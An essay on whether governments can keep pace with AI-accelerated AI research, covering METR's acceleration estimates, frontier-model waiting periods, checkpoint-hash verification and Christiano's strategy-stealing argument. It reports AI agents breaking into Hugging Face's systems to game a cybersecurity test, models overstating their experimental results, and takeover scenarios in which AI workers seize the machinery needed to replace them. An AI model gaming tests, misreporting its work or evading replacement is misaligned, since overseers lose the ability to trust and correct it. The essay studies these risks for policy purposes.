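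Tests at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, give this view some support. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results as they would a person's. The best two models scored 65% on average. They also note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that then led Epoch's index of capabilities. None met the group's standard for an employee.

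Slow adoption would give governments more time to respond to job losses, because those depend on the decisions of thousands of employers. It would offer less protection against a technology that does harm as soon as one group uses it, such as a new weapon. It would also do little to slow research inside AI companies, which get new models before anyone else and are already willing to use them.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

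The best evidence from inside such a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the researchers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the last year as in the previous two. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

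The estimate is rough. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). An unusually slow period before late 2025 may also have made later progress look faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the factor falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would with an ordinary study.

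Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for AI progress to double in speed, researchers must get much more than twice as much done. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers need to get four to nine times as much done. The easiest improvements also run out sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside the company.

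In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar average estimate, that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Such estimates can be badly wrong. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial in early 2025 in which software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

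Cotra's picture is close to asymmetric acceleration, with the researchers inside the company and the regulators outside it. But it also shows that AI research is still far from a tenfold speed-up, since roughly ten times the labour has produced twice the progress. By the square-root rule, making algorithms improve ten times as fast would take a hundred times the labour, even before the easy improvements run out.

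METR has also started to measure the effect of better models by experiment. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model matched the other group's final result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot used a single task and compared two models, rather than work with and without AI.

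AI working alone did much worse in a test by Epoch AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique that matched one people had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

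These findings are compatible because METR measured what people achieve with AI, while Epoch measured what AI can do alone. An assistant that sets up experiments quickly can speed up a good researcher's work even if it doesn't have good ideas. One Anthropic employee told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try many more. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might. Epoch tested only one technique, so the score might have been better or worse with another.

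The larger question is whether AI will reach *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He argues that a doubling rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

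### A deadline that keeps moving

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project revised their estimates sharply after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), every forecaster expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They calculate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its former rate. That fits METR's figures if AI's 80% share applies to the exponent, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7.

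In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, at the time gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress so much by November. METR's finding was the largest single reason for the change in the forecast, so the new forecast isn't independent support for that finding. The forecast could move back just as quickly if the redacted evidence turned out to be weaker than METR thought.

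If the new forecast is right, a government that planned in August for a deadline around 2029 had lost more than a year by November. It is in the position of the Hamburg director, who didn't know when the ship would fill. She could at least have asked the shipping line how much space was left, but outsiders can't easily find out how far AI research has got. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the acceleration is much harder to see from released models alone. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought that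 those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this in November, so *N* in the formula for the decision window came almost four months late for everyone outside the company.

### How quickly legislatures act

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared lawmakers to Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. He wrote that AI models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. He accepts that this slowness is often justified because governments have great power and shouldn't use it hastily. He is also chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that set the pace of AI development.

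California took about 23 months from the first bill to bring into force a law on frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time they are trained. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. If AI progress has since doubled in speed, another law that took as long would arrive after nearly four years' worth of progress at the old rate. At ten times the old rate, it would arrive after about 19 years' worth.

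Anthropic supported SB 53, a transparency law. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a stricter law might have imposed pointless rules and missed the real dangers. Five months after SB 53 took effect, he wrote that the risks had become clear and that transparency was no longer enough. He now wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models. A legislature that acts early therefore has to guess at the risks, and one that waits for better evidence may pass a well-designed law for a situation that has already changed.

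Legislatures can act much faster when they agree that there is an emergency. In 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's proposal. But the banks were failing publicly, and a speed-up in research that shows up mainly in a company's private data is less likely to produce that kind of agreement. Legislators who write a law in two weeks also have little time to find their mistakes.

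### Which choices can wait

A government short of time could put off some questions and answer others provisionally, leaving more time to deliberate on those it can't easily revisit. The table sorts some choices that a compressed century might bring. The entries are judgements, and people could reasonably dispute several.

| Choice | Cost of waiting | Can people reverse it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Income support for people who lose jobs to AI | Families go without money | Yes, in the next budget |
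| Approving a new drug | Patients go untreated | Mostly, though some may already have been harmed |
| Giving AI systems political rights | Possible injustice, if they have moral standing | Hard, once they can vote |
| Dividing up resources in space | Small until someone can reach them | Hard, once owners have built there |
| Replacing soldiers with AI loyal to one leader | A rival might do it first | Perhaps never |
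| Publishing the design of a new biological weapon | None | No |

A parliament can decide quickly about income support because it can correct even serious mistakes later. The decision about the biological weapon is also easy, because keeping the design secret has no downside and leaves every option open. Deciding whether to build a loyal army is much harder. A country without one can still build it next year, which favours waiting, but a government that fears a rival's army may not feel able to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that soldiers and officials can refuse to support a dictator, and that AI built to obey one person would remove this check. An intent-corrigible AI would make the problem worse if its overseer were that person.

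Other decisions get harder the longer people wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that countries can agree to share power only before an intelligence explosion, presumably because a country already far ahead has little reason to share. Early rules can also last by accident. The internet still runs on technical standards that engineers chose decades ago, and the first rules for AI agents, such as those on who is liable for the harm they do, could last as long.

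AI advisers might help governments think faster, and slowing AI development would give them longer to think. Lawmakers can also make some permanent choices temporary. A country could grant mining rights on the Moon for ten years instead of for ever, or pass a law on AI agents that expires after two years unless parliament renews it. But each expiry date adds another decision, and if technology advanced at ten times the old pace, a two-year law would have to last through twenty years' worth of new technology.

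## Waiting periods for new frontier models

Governments that can't decide faster could try to slow AI research instead. In the second half of 2026, many people at the leading AI companies asked for ways to do this, and one of them, Anthropic, began to delay some of its own work.

### From a petition to a 14-day wait

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the pace of AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories eventually numbered 1,386 and included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, but didn't call for the slowdown itself. Their reason was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

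That summer, AI agents at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training as a result. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI so that society has time to protect itself.

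In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) cited that incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors as reasons to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for the United States and described what Anthropic was already doing.

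| Measure | What it delays | What continues | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | The start of training for Anthropic's next model, from November to January | Research with existing models | Anthropic |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to make later models more capable | Safety and security work with the new model, and all research with older ones | Anthropic, as an experiment |
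| Proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | The same use | Other uses of the new model, and all research with older ones | Every frontier company, if Congress passes it |
| Pause in general release | Public access to Anthropic's new frontier models | Use inside the company | Anthropic, until its misuse filters improve |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic delayed this stage for its next model mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay. The company will extend the delay if progress on safety is too slow by January, and may lengthen the 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines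 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Under the proposed law, a government agency could make the 60 to 90 days much longer.

None of these measures stops all AI research the way a circuit breaker stops all trading in a market, so they give people much less extra time to decide than a full halt would.

### How a wait turns into time gained

During a wait, researchers carry on with the model they already have. Suppose the wait is *w* days and research would go *r* times as fast with the new model. In *w* days with the old model, the company then does as much as it could have done in *w*/*r* days with the new one. The wait therefore sets it back by

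*w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days

If the new model makes research one and a half times as fast, a 60-day wait delays research by 20 days. If it makes research twice as fast, the delay is 30 days. If it doesn't speed up research at all, even an indefinite wait causes no delay. The rule therefore has little effect at first but slows research more as AI contributes more to it, which is presumably why Amodei compares the rule to the control rod in a nuclear reactor.

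Each new model has its own waiting period, so the delays add up. In the hypothetical example below, a company finishes Model 1 on day 0 and could use it to help build Model 2 in 120 days. Every model requires the same amount of work, and each makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous model did.

| | Finished with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | day 120 | day 125 | day 140 |
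| Model 3 | day 200 | day 209 | day 240 |
| Model 4 | day 253 | day 267 | day 313 |
| Model 5 | day 289 | day 308 | day 367 |
| Model 6 | day 313 | day 336 | day 404 |
| Model 7 | day 328 | day 356 | day 436 |

The short wait delays Model 7 by 28 days, and the long wait delays it by a little over 100. The long wait also gives people 31 days to examine Model 6 before a stronger model exists, instead of 16. Under the long wait, from Model 5 onwards, the company finishes each new model before it is allowed to use the previous one, so it has to build each one with models at least two generations older than the one it is building.

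### What the forecasters calculated

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose timelines appeared in the previous section. They found that a 60-day wait for each new model would delay ASI by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delay is small because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the newest one.

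In the AI Futures Project's model, better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. The model takes the growth of computing power as given. It assumes that AI gets better at judging which experiments are worth running, by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Three standard deviations is roughly the gap between a typical researcher and the best of 700. The model treats the step from automated AI research to superintelligence as a continuation of the same process.

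Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives medians from the group's own calculations for two milestones that come before superintelligence. The table shows them beside Gould and Bostock's results.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
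| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delay grows from left to right because later milestones come after more waiting periods. The two sets of figures agree well, as expected, since both come from the same group's modelling.

Lifland reports that putting off a pretraining run for six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is longer than the 14-day wait, but it happens once, whereas the 14-day figures assume that the company waits after every new model. Anthropic's researchers also kept working through those six weeks, so they should be able to start the January run with better methods than they had in November.

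These numbers measure different things. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is how much later superintelligence arrives if a rule applies repeatedly. The two to three days is how much later dangerous capabilities arrive if one training run starts late. When Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", he is thinking of the race between US companies, which he says are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right that research makes up most of the lost time, the sacrifice is probably smaller than Amodei suggests. The delay gives engineers six more weeks to get protections for the next model's weights in place before the model exists, but it gives governments hardly any more time to prepare for dangerous AI.

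All of this depends on uncertain forecasts. Lifland's figures for waits of 60 to 90 days are based on the generous assumptions that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. The same group expects AI research to be fully automated during 2027, so a law that took as long as California's to come into force would be too late to impose most of the waits that were supposed to add up.

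The path after that point is also disputed. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed one main assumption, so that AI improves much more slowly at research whose real value is hard to measure. AI that can match top experts at almost everything then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. This 20-month delay is about five times what a 60-day wait would gain. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that many sceptics expect a bottleneck at this stage, because AI would need data from fields outside AI research, and that METR's findings about Anthropic can't settle the question. If the sceptics are right, governments have more time than the forecasts suggest, with or without a wait.

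### Whether to pause instead

In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the measures proposed so far would not gain that much time. At the rate they found for a 60-day wait, each model would have to wait nearly six months to gain one year. The required wait is probably longer, since each day of waiting gained less in the 60-day case than in the 14-day one. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested that only models at least nine months old should help with AI research.

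Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland's group disagrees with the last of these arguments. Its members don't think researchers are a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. They would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. According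 to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

The two sides agree more on tactics than on the goal. Lifland welcomes the waiting period and thinks even 14 days is useful practice, though he wants a longer one. But he prefers a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research. A cap would also limit research done with older models, which a waiting period doesn't affect.

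The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is dismissive of a 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, so six waits would total 84 days. His estimate is more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days because he assumes, for the sake of argument, that no progress happens during the waits. He also thinks that six generations may be an overestimate.

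Häggström's deeper objection is moral. Anthropic recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt one alone. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). How much time stopping alone would gain depends on what the company's rivals do, so the case for SURA rests heavily on the hope that a company giving up its place in the race would shock governments into acting.

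In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also wants AI to slow down but doesn't trust companies to do it. He notes that Amodei's worries in September weren't enough to delay Anthropic's plan to go public. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank, and that evaluators without such backing are more like the accountants who approved Enron's books before it collapsed. He would hold companies liable for what their AI does and enforce the law strictly.

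Karpf wrote this before Amodei's second essay, which narrows the disagreement. Amodei now wants government to be able to block dangerous training runs as well as releases, and says that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is vital but isn't enough alone. That seems right for this problem, because courts award damages only after the harm, and a disaster could be too large for any company to pay for. Karpf's suspicion still has some force, because Anthropic chose the length of its own wait, decides which models are advanced enough to need one, and can end the experiment at any time.

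### Rivals who don't wait

Like the Hamburg and Rotterdam directors, an AI company stands to lose if it waits and its competitors don't, and it has much more money at stake. The Straits Times suggests that investor pressure helps explain why Anthropic chose a 14-day waiting period when Amodei recommends at least 60 days.

If only one company waits, it can delay the first dangerous model by at most its lead over its closest rival. For example, if it could build such a model by 1 June and its rival by 20 June, its wait would gain at most 19 days. In November, the top two models on Epoch AI's index came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and their scores were almost equal. A wait by Anthropic alone may therefore delay the first dangerous model very little, however much it slows Anthropic. Its main value would be to show that a wait is practical and to reveal problems before a legislature requires one.

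A US law would bind all American companies at once, but not Chinese ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei estimates the US is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, the 126 days gained by a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead.

Chinese companies might not keep to a waiting period. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones as well. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and the methods they could steal would be less advanced. *America First* considers whether the United States could therefore slow down without China's agreement. This only works as long as Chinese developers rely heavily on American work, and a long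 slowdown would give them time and reason to stop relying on it. Amodei would combine the wait with tighter controls on exports to China.

An agreement with China would remove the problem if each side could check on the other. Before the US–China talks of September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it didn't expect a treaty. That month the two presidents agreed on the channel for AI incidents described earlier, which could help them explain an accident but doesn't slow research.

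### Checking that a company has waited

A stock exchange's halt is public, but outsiders can't see which model a company's researchers are using. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way to check:

1. While it trains a model, the developer regularly saves a copy, called a checkpoint.
2. It computes a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights, and files it with an auditor. The auditor never needs the model itself.
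3. For a fixed number of days, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait could start at 10 days and rise to 90.
4. Afterwards the developer may use it for other work. If anyone asks, the auditor can compare its hash with the one on file.

The rule would cover any model substantially more capable than the last one to finish its wait, so a company couldn't escape it by improving its models in many small steps. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example to fight a model that is already doing damage.

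The company could keep training the same model during the wait. annawang considered requiring training to pause too but decided against it, partly because developers would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing. Delaying training would also let improved methods accumulate, so the next run could make a larger jump in capability.

A hash proves that a checkpoint existed on a certain date, but not that nobody has used it since. Someone would have to check that by examining records of what ran on the company's computers. Evaluators with employee-level access could do this, and Anthropic has begun to work with some such evaluators. A government would need the same access at every company the law covers.

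Capabilities research is also hard to define. Anthropic lets its safety and security teams use a new model immediately. If they use it to find a way to make training more reliable, this may help prevent accidents and also make the next model more capable. Even an honest company would have to argue about such cases, and a dishonest one could label its capabilities research as safety work. A ban on all use of the new model would be easier to check, but it would keep the best tool from the people whose work the wait is meant to help.

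### The antitrust suit

Competitors that agree to a waiting period may be breaking US antitrust law, which forbids companies from agreeing to limit competition. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption so that companies could talk about safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

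The suit could do harm even if it fails, because lawyers may now advise chief executives against saying in public that their companies would slow down if others did. Such statements let rivals learn that an arrangement is possible without holding a private meeting.

An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, could reduce the legal risk without new legislation. They could announce that they will judge good-faith joint safety research under the "rule of reason", which means weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. Otherwise companies have to fear that a court will treat their cooperation as illegal whatever its purpose. Such guidance wouldn't necessarily protect an agreement to delay products, because a delay affects customers far more directly than shared research does.

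A company doesn't need an agreement with its competitors to wait on its own or to obey a law that requires waiting. Antitrust law is therefore mainly an obstacle to companies voluntarily agreeing to wait, which they could otherwise do much sooner than Congress can pass a bill.

### What people would do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about how an advanced AI goes wrong. He says they can learn an almost endless amount about this from current models.

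Anthropic has given some idea of how it would use extra time. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are now moving too, according to Parekh. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models found many of them. It is unclear from the count how many were serious. Moving staff itself also slows capabilities research, which estimates of the pretraining delay's effect may not take into account.

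The length of the waiting period limits what safety testers can discover. A test that follows a group of agents for a month can't finish in 14 days. As models become more capable, annawang expects them to have more problems that emerge only over long tasks, through memory, or when many agents work together, and so wants the waiting period to grow over time.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes an amendment that would let a company use a model to build its successor only after the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Millions of users would find faults that a small team misses, and governments would see what AI can do before it helps build something stronger. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, makes a similar proposal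 and calculates from METR's data that Anthropic's internal models were on average more capable than its public ones between February and September.

Anthropic is currently holding back new frontier models from the public until its misuse filters improve. Under Patel's amendment, it couldn't use those models for capabilities research either. Releasing a powerful model also makes it available to criminals and foreign competitors. Patel responds that released models could refuse to do advanced AI research, and that a company shouldn't trust its filters to catch a rogue AI in its own data centre if they can't stop a user from making a weapon.

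These waits would help legislators much less. California took 23 months to bring its law on frontier models into force, and even a 126-day wait would cover less than a fifth of that time. A short wait is much more useful once a law has given an official the power to block a model, because 60 days may well be enough for that official to read the test results, question the developer and decide.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, giving safety research some of the customers' share early on cuts that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Also taking computing power from capabilities research, which delays more capable models, lowers either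 result by at most one more percentage point. On these figures, how a company uses its computing power matters far more than how long it waits. But the model assumes that more computing power produces useful safety knowledge, and it limits how long a new capability can be delayed, so it can't show what a pause of several years would achieve.

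## Leaving competition to AI while people deliberate

Waiting periods slow AI developers down so that people can keep up. In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed nearly the opposite approach, letting AIs compete as fast as they can and freeing people from having to keep up.

Christiano wants to separate deliberation from competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He fears that competition will speed up as AI takes it over, and that people under this pressure will delegate to whichever AI is available first. If they had time, they would delegate only when they trusted an AI's judgement more than their own.

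### How the proposal works

Christiano's example has two rivals, Alice and Bob, who each have an intent-corrigible AI.

1. The AIs compete on their behalf. They earn money, fight if they have to, and keep Alice and Bob safe.
2. Alice and Bob think and talk at their own pace. They lose almost nothing by staying out of the competition, because their own efforts would add so little to what their AIs do.
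3. Once they know what they want, they tell their AIs how to use what they have gathered.

Rivals still set deadlines under this arrangement, but the AIs have to meet them instead of people. The Hamburg director's AI would book space on the ship immediately, and she would decide later whose coffee to load or whether to resell the space. This works because the space is useful whatever she decides. Christiano calls such resources *flexible influence*.

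Alice and Bob could instead agree to stop competing until they had made up their minds. Christiano called this a tall order, since they would have to give up both fighting and any economic development that might later favour one of them. A pause would also shift power, for instance by making a strong army less valuable, and whoever stood to lose would resist it. He didn't rule out a pause, but he wanted something that could work in the meantime.

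Christiano imagined people deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps for a generation, but conceded to a commenter that so much time might not be realistic. Delay itself would lose little, since he estimated that settling space a year later would forfeit roughly a billionth of its value. The danger is that a rival settles it first, so he expected people to need quick agreements that keep those who move slowly from losing out.

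### The strategy-stealing assumption

The plan fails if an AI acting for people who are still deliberating loses to an AI that serves no one. It therefore depends on the premise Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) described in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. For any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources must have a comparable strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence.

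The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, having an extra mark never hurts a player. Suppose the player who goes second had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be second and use the same strategy. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

Suppose that people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People could split into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and each group could copy what the AI does. On average, each group should do as well as the AI, which leaves people with 99%.

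This depends heavily on the copies being as good as the original. If the unaligned AI has a one-time advantage that doubles its resources relative to everyone else's, the human share falls only to 98%. If it doubles them every year, people hold less than half after seven years. Christiano thinks an AI that cares more than people do about the distant future might get such a one-time advantage. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, replied that even this could make people lose much of the future's potential value.

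Dai also pointed out, in the comments on paulfchristiano's post, that the assumption is a goal, since researchers would have to make it true. Solving alignment is the largest part of making it true. If people can't get their own AIs to use the best strategies on their behalf, only the unaligned AI can use those strategies. People also have to eat and breathe, so their AIs must protect a habitable planet. An AI without people to look after can spend that effort on winning.

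Mistakes in delegating to AI may be permanent. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared AIs to employees. A dishonest employee might embezzle a little money, but a hundred billion AI workers could take control of the machinery their employer would need to replace them. Alice therefore has to be right about whether her AI is aligned before she leaves the competition to it, and she has to decide while Bob's AI is already competing.

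### One side wins before the talks end

Even if Alice and Bob each have a perfectly aligned AI, they may take too long to reach an agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice's AI doubles her resources every year while Bob's increases his by 60%.

| Years of talks | Alice's resources | Bob's resources | Alice's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 75% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 110 | 90% |
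| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12,089 | 99% |

At the start, Alice and her rival would both gladly have promised to treat the loser well, because neither knew who would lose. After ten years, Alice has much less reason to promise anything. Their deadline for agreeing is therefore the moment they can tell who is winning, which neither of them chose.

Christiano suggests the parties quickly make a minimal agreement and leave the details for later. They could agree not to look at the results of the competition until they have a proper settlement. Or they could agree to divide everything long afterwards, according to a very accurate prediction of what they would have settled on if they had never seen the results.

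Christiano's strangest suggestion doesn't require Alice and Bob to agree beforehand. If Alice wins, she could simulate what Bob would have done had he won. If the simulations are good enough, Alice can't tell whether she really won or is herself a simulation that a victorious Bob is running to find out how generous she would have been. That gives her a reason to be generous. He admits that these ideas are weird and that he has no real solution.

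A short promise seems the most practical of these, but obedient AIs make it harder to keep. If Alice orders her intent-corrigible AI to break the promise in year ten, it will. Bob would want her AI to be unable to obey that order, but then Alice would lose some of the control that made the AI safe to use.

### Persuasion reaches the overseers

Alice and Bob can't deliberate in complete isolation, because they need to learn from each other and settle their differences. Each then has a motive to mislead the other or exploit the other's fears. Each also has a motive to become cleverer faster, to manipulate the other or resist manipulation, and this restarts the race they were trying to escape.

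Christiano worries about this more than about the balance of power, and doesn't think alignment solves it. Alignment may even make the consequences more serious, because anyone who talks Alice into a bad idea also gets her AI's help without having to hack it.

Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, and meet again when they are ready. But either might have turned hostile by then, and the other would find it hard to tell. Christiano suggests that they could share detailed records of what they did while apart. They could also agree on rules against manipulation, preferably before either suspects the other of it. One commenter feared a future in which small groups whose members trust each other keep deliberating well, but nobody outside believes what they learn.

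Such rules would need a workable definition of manipulation. In 2021, Dai thought that almost nobody was working on one and that a sane civilisation would have many people doing so.

### When competition stops correcting mistakes

People who have to compete can lose influence by thinking badly. Christiano imagines that Alice doesn't bother to decide what her resources are for, that Bob's community reasons so badly that it reaches insane conclusions, and that Charlie is careless enough to eventually build a misaligned AI. Normally all three would lose influence to more careful people, but they keep it, however badly they think, if their AIs compete for them.

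He still favours the separation on balance, though he finds this side of it scary. People could check their thinking by asking where their choices would make them lose out in open competition, and whether they stand by those choices anyway. Countries could compete to be good places to live instead of in war. Society could also restrict what people may do with their resources until they show they are competent to decide, although somebody would have to judge their competence.

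Dai asked whether people have ever deliberated well without competitive pressure. In his account, the European Enlightenment's habits of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, standards of reasoning might drift as clothing fashions do, since people often adopt beliefs to show which group they belong to.

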